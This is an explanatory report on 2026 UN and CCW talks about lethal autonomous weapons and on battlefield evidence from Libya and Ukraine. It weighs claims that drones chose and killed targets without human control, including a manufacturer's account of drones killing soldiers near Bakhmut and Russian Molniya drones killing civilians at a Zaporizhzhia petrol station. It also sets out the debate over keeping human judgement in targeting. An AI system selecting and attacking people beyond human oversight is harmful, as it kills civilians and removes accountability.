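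In another session of the expert group, recorded in a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained why he had deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, but changing it to "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. So he took the paragraph out and left it for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but did not block the text.

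Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the best account of the other late deletions. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but does not say which state asked for which change. Austria, which was present, said that "a few delegations" had introduced many of the changes at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

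The narrower reference to law matters most outside battle. Panama and Bangladesh had argued that other branches of law, including human rights law, can also apply when armed forces use these weapons. Human Rights Watch describes the final scope as international humanitarian law (IHL) only. The phrase In den Bosch used, "international law applicable in armed conflict", may be a little wider, but neither version is aimed at police forces or border guards in peacetime.

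The July draft also required a weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December text had not. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL and that states interpreted them differently. On 3 September In den Bosch tried to keep them in the text by explaining what each required. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report contains none of the four.

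Article 36 had made predictable, reliable and transparent technology the first of its four elements, and reliability is the easiest of these properties for testers to measure. According to the chair, the report still calls for people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it. This is a weaker demand than reliability, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable.

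Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text good enough to start negotiations. The text still states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The Stop Killer Robots campaign was more critical, telling Reuters that states had diluted three years of work "in the last hours". The talks ran past midnight, so some reports date the agreement to 5 September. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps a meeting officially on its last scheduled day.

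### What Turkey put on record

On the last evening, Turkey explained at length what it was and was not accepting. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

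Turkey also said in its statement that it interprets the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, as referring only to obligations that each state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want to indirectly take on its rules, such as those on precautions and legal reviews. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Turkey's statement does not change the text for any other state. The ICRC would dispute little of what Turkey said about control, since it also denies that it is proposing a new standard or constant control of the weapon. But the ICRC wants a treaty because it thinks existing law leaves too much open, while Turkey wants the elements to remain a technical reference.

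### The ICRC's two missing rules

In August 2026 the ICRC told delegations that the July draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations but lacked two rules that a treaty would need. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out both rules, which would go further than existing IHL.

One proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police might use these weapons, although human rights law generally allows such force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

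The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These are nearly always lawful targets, but in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while may have gone back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. The ICRC traces this restriction to earlier drafts, including the December one, but the December draft says "military objects" and leaves out "by nature".

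Applied to the weapons of 2012, these rules would allow Phalanx to fire at missiles and the Harpy to dive at radars. The Harpy would be allowed even if it killed the radar's crew, because its target profile is a radar, not a person. A sentry gun that shot intruders by itself would be illegal. A missile that picked out insurgents' pickup trucks in Afghanistan would also be illegal, because a pickup is a military target only while fighters are using it.

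The restriction would make defence harder, because a crew could not leave an automatic gun to deal with converted fishing boats full of explosives, which are dangerous but not military by nature. It also would not prevent mistaken identity, since the captain's carrier is military by nature and her munition might still hit a tractor. It would at least prevent attacks on objects that the weapon identifies correctly but that have become civilian. After the review conference in November, the ICRC was still calling for a ban on targeting people, so its proposal had not persuaded enough states.

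### Two more years

Parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners wanted the one in November 2026 to start treaty negotiations. In the joint appeal *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the convention. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55%). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward a formal proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

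Austria had warned in September that another mandate just to deliberate would not resolve anything, and said states should base a protocol on the agreed elements. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support, and China asked for one that was mutually acceptable.

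The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

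This is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to produce elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal form. The group must now produce the instrument itself and recommend a legal form. But its members still decide by consensus, so any one of the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold further talks a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She admitted the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

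### Votes in the General Assembly

States have been able to show support for new rules much more easily in the UN General Assembly, where they vote and no single country can block a resolution. In December 2023, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In December 2024, it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged consultations in New York. Russia voted against both resolutions.

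In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolution had more than twice as many supporters as the 76 states that had asked for negotiations by September. Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than joining a campaign for a treaty, and the Assembly includes many countries that are not parties to the CCW.

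The Assembly also voted on related subjects in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A resolution on military uses of AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. Another resolution, which demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those that voted against it. The British and French votes do not show whether the two countries objected to the demand for human control or to another part of the text.

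None of these resolutions requires a state to change its weapons. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, where no opponent could veto the text, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia has said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to it. A treaty made elsewhere could contain both of the ICRC's missing rules, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel probably would not join.

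## How much has battlefield practice changed since 2012?

Pilots fired all 506 weapons that US Air Force drones released in Afghanistan in 2012. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* cites Pentagon official Travis Metz's estimate that Ukraine will build six to seven million small attack drones in 2026. People still fly most drones in the war in Ukraine by remote control, but many drones can now finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot, and a few have reportedly picked their own targets and killed people.

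The evidence for these changes is uneven. Some claims come from officials, often in governments at war. Others come from manufacturers trying to sell drones, or from press reports that repeat what officials and manufacturers said. Independent documentation is rare and usually covers a drone's parts rather than its decision-making.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself using its camera and image-recognition software. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised software that could recognise vehicles and people. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports that up to 20 of the drones could work as a swarm.

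In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. In the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) wrote that uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers, as had other loitering munitions. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of these autonomous systems and said that they "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Several news organisations took this to mean that a machine might have hunted people by itself for the first time.

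The panel did not go that far. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked which targets, and the sentence about connectivity describes how people had programmed the drones, not what happened in any particular attack. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel did not say whether anyone had died.

James Vincent of The Verge was also cautious, but he read the panel as reporting "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces. The longer extract in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* suggests that he misread it. The sentence before the one about casualties is about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, so the "casualties" seem to be those systems. Jack McDonald of King's College London observed that even a confirmed death would have been hard to attribute to one drone. Government forces were also firing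 howitzers and rockets.

The panel also had little means of establishing whether a drone had attacked autonomously. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the war and the pandemic forced its members to work mostly at a distance, from testimony and social media. Someone would have needed to monitor a drone's radio signals to know that it had flown without a link. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. The denial is also weak evidence, because the company had good commercial reasons to make it and had advertised software that selects targets.

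The Kargu-2 raises the same difficulty as South Korea's border gun. The analyst Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", though he thought the panel had heavily implied autonomous use. The panel's report is official, but on this point it is evidence of what the drones may have been able to do, not evidence that a machine chose and killed a person.

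In August 2021, five months after the report, the ICRC told the CCW's expert group that armed forces still kept autonomous weapons under tight constraints, using them mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. That was also a fair description of practice in 2012, except for the Harpy and a few other weapons that operators could not call back after launch.

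### Why jamming favours terminal guidance

In Ukraine, unlike in Afghanistan in 2012, both armies jam each other's satellite navigation, video and control signals, so pilots often lose contact with a drone just before it hits.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, which helps to explain the timing. Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a target, the enemy has put a jammer of equal power beside the target, and the drone flies in a straight line from one to the other. Then:

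Jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

| Distance left to target | Strength of jammer's signal compared with pilot's |
|---|---|
| 5 km | Equal |
| 2 km | 16 times |
| 1 km | 81 times |
| 500 m | 361 times |

Real radios can resist some jamming, for example by switching frequencies, but hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses, communicates with its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection even without jamming, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

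The pilot therefore needs help mainly in the last few seconds, after choosing the target. Terminal guidance provides that help without having to work out what is worth attacking, which is a much harder task.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls the function "target lock" and says that many Ukrainian drones have it. The pilot finds a target in the video and marks it. The guidance software then tracks the marked object and corrects the drone's course to stay on it, and continues to do this if the link fails. Companies also sell this function as a separate module, such as The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which fits several types of drone.

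VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-controlled village close to the border. Surveillance drone footage had suggested that a Russian drone team was moving into some abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot, known as Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a small drone with target lock. His navigator compared the picture with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked on and handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact as it neared the ground, but it kept the building in view and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers.

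People chose that target, so the attack resembles the captain's first version more than her third. But Lipa lost the chance to change his mind, which a Reaper crew kept for most of a missile's flight. If a Bumblebee diving at 100 km/h lost its link 500 metres from the warehouse, it would take another 18 seconds to arrive, and nobody could divert it if a farmer walked up to the door.

### How many, how good and how expensive?

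The available figures are mostly about quantity:

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones Ukraine will build in 2026 | 6 to 7 million | Pentagon official |
| Combat flights by Bumblebees up to spring 2025 | More than 1,000 | Manufacturer's documents |
| Share of Russian losses at the front caused by drones | About 95% | Ukraine's former defence minister |
| Price of a computer module found in Russian drones | A few hundred dollars | Press reports |

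A thousand flights is very few compared with production of about 500,000 drones a month, even allowing for the different dates. Pilots told VTC News that the number of Bumblebee flights had since multiplied, but drones that people fly all the way to the target still outnumber the newer types and cause most of the casualties. The 95% figure covers drones of every kind, so it does not measure how much of the killing involves terminal guidance.

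None of these figures is a hit rate. At Borysivka two ordinary drones failed and one Bumblebee succeeded, which is encouraging but far too small a sample. A useful comparison would send both types against similar targets under the same jamming and count how often each hit the object its pilot had marked and how often it hit something else. Russian engineers who examined a captured Bumblebee noted the limitations of a prototype but expected the technology to prove effective. Their opinion is useful because they had no reason to advertise the drone, but it was based on the hardware rather than a count of hits.

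### Locking on and searching

Software sometimes loses the object the pilot marked, perhaps because smoke hides it. Many systems then try to find it again, which UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* calls "automatic target reacquisition". If two similar lorries are on the road, the drone could reacquire the wrong one. That would be an error in carrying out the pilot's choice, but it would still kill the people in the second lorry.

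One expert interviewed by UNN described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, after which it loses contact and "begins searching for and identifying" the target by itself. The operator has chosen a place and a type of target but has not marked a specific object, so the software chooses one. If the drone searches only when the link fails, it can be remotely operated on one flight and autonomous on the next. The expert thought operators would remain necessary for some time, because a drone sent 200 km by itself might go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

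Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb falls somewhere between locking on and searching. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in lorries, and Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route using AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. The official account leaves unclear whether the software only carried out the planners' choice of particular parked bombers or made part of the choice itself by searching for any aircraft of the right shape.

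### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The most explicit claim that drones have searched for people and killed them comes from a manufacturer. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut. He said ten small drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them.

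Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." The drones were to destroy whatever they found in the area. Afterwards, pilots flew other drones over it and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Nobody saw the attack, and there is no recording of it. Artillery or another drone could have killed the soldiers, since that part of the front was heavily contested. Kokhanovskyy was not there and did not name the unit that was, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the attack. The date is also unclear, because he placed the test two years earlier but also during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which took place in 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026)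 rightly adds "if true" to its summary.

The story is still plausible. The technology was simple enough by then, and a manufacturer who only wanted publicity might have chosen a claim less likely to cause him legal trouble. But it is a manufacturer's second-hand account. If it is accurate, the test went well beyond what armed forces accepted from the Harpy, because the drones attacked people directly and had no distinctive radar signal to guide them. A wounded soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind would have been in the same danger as anyone else.

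Kokhanovskyy called it a single test and said that the technology was not in wider use. People from defence companies said at the same press event that Ukraine requires a person to identify and confirm the target, though officials were discussing with them whether to relax the rule. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* also quotes Major Danylo Polozhukho, an officer in another drone regiment, as saying that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop and does not use drones that select and attack targets by themselves.

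Ukraine has nevertheless continued to experiment. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until 2026, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. His statement fits the companies' description of the rule only if tests are exempt or the rule has since changed.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

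On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russia produces in large numbers. Ukrainian officials concluded that people had sent it to the petrol station and that its software had then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to steer around a nearby building.

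Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in the area since May. Three days before the deaths, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) relayed a warning from a specialist known as Flash that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous Molniya there on a large scale. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of them.

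Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the Ukrainian evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The memory was not encrypted, so they could read the pictures of the terrain and the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

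Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna may just be following a programmed route to a fixed point. The computer could be there for navigation, because a drone can find its way when satellite signals are jammed by comparing camera images with stored pictures. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. Only the code can show that the software was choosing among objects, and the people who read it were Ukrainian experts.

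Journalists photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the computers were its product. The hardware is therefore independently documented, but the account of how targets were selected in the fatal attack comes from only one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Some later accounts of her statement left out the condition that the findings be confirmed.

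If the Ukrainian account is right, the software played a fairly small part. People had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and anyone standing there would have been at risk from a piloted drone too. But a pilot could have seen the student and turned the drone away. Propane tanks are usually found near civilians, unlike the radars that the Harpy hunts.

Ukraine's military intelligence says another Russian drone, the V2U, also selects its own targets. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* mentions a third type, the MS001, which Ukrainian air defence units intercepted in the Sumy region. The evidence for both is again an official claim from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, supported by the parts found inside the drones.

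### Robots on the ground

Armed ground robots were almost absent from the battlefield in 2012. Fedorov wants to replace most of Ukraine's front-line infantry with "sensors, machine guns on automatic turrets and drones", according to NV. In September 2026 he launched an "Army of Robots". According to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), he aims to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months and to capture a Russian position without infantry within a year. Rzeczpospolita reports that the first humanoid robots have reached the Ukrainian front and that armed ones are meant to follow.

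These are ambitions, and they leave open whether a person or the machine would decide to fire. An "automatic turret" might find and track a soldier but wait for an operator's order to shoot, as South Korea's border gun did in its 2010 trial, or it might shoot by itself. Fedorov's sequence suggests that people would make the decision at first. He expects robots and remote piloting to take over the front line, then autonomous systems that attack targets, and eventually battles between AI-controlled drones.

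A ground robot that loses its link to its operator can stop and hold its fire, whereas a drone in a dive will hit something whatever its software does. Engineers therefore have less reason to let the ground robot finish an attack on its own, unless its commanders would rather risk a wrong shot than lose the position.

### Sudan, the Middle East and the United States

By March 2026 the press had also reported AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. "Semi-autonomous" normally implies that a person picked the target or group, so these reports are not evidence of machines choosing whom to kill. They also lack the detail to establish what the software did, and Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. In Gaza the most detailed testimony concerns Lavender, which only proposed targets.

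The United States is buying drones in much larger numbers than before. A Pentagon programme with a budget of $1.1 billion will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027, according to NV, which cites Reuters. That is about $5,500 a drone if the whole budget goes on those orders. At the rate Metz gave, Ukraine makes that many drones in less than two weeks. The official figures do not show how many of the American drones will have terminal guidance, or whether any will search for targets.

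Lrytas repeats a claim that the United States is developing two weapons that can find and destroy targets by themselves, a flying drone called Goalkeeper and a naval drone called Whiplash. The claim is second-hand and concerns development, not use. The Pentagon's 2023 directive would require senior review of most such weapons. The Americans are also learning from Ukraine, which signed documents in July 2026 letting them test its drones.

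### Who still chooses the target?

The cases compare as follows:

| System | Who selects the target | Who can stop the attack | If the link fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Pilot or software, unclear which | Unclear | Could attack without one, according to the UN panel | Official, from indirect evidence; maker denies autonomous attacks |
| Ukrainian drones with target lock | Pilot | Pilot, while the link works | Drone continues to the marked target | Press reports and soldiers' accounts |
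| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Planners, perhaps partly software | Pilot, while the link works | Drone follows its route and detonates at a detected target | Official claim |
| Test near Bakhmut | Software, within an area people chose | Nobody | No link during the search | Maker's claim |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Software | Not stated | Not stated | Official claim |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People chose the site, software the object | Nobody | No link | Official claim; hardware independently documented |
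| V2U | Software | Not stated | Navigates by camera | Official claim by Ukraine |
| Ukraine's planned armed ground robots | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Press reports of goals |

A person still usually chooses each target for drones that attack people and vehicles. Zhluktenko says all the systems now deployed largely keep a human in the loop. Meduza reports that until now armed forces have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it. Ukrainian soldiers have an interest in saying so, but the claim is supported by the fact that drones flown by people all the way still dominate. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, quoted by Главком, thinks human control also remains more effective at this stage of the war, which would give commanders a practical reason to keep it.

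The pilot's decision to attack has become harder to reverse. With target lock, it may be final once the link to the drone fails. This matters little if the drone is two seconds from a tank in an open field, but much more if it locked on from far away in a town.

Human approval could weaken further as each operator supervises more drones. Ukraine hopes that autonomy will let one person handle many drones at once by leaving each operator fewer decisions to make. Someone supervising twenty drones would have far less time for each target than Lipa and his navigator had for one warehouse.

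Human control is weakest over drones that fly without a link to an operator and search for a category of object. People still choose the area and the category, but nobody checks what is beside the target when the drone arrives. In 2012 armed forces mostly reserved such weapons for use against radars, submarines and armoured vehicles. If the Ukrainian evidence is sound, Russia has used drones of this kind in a city, each with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
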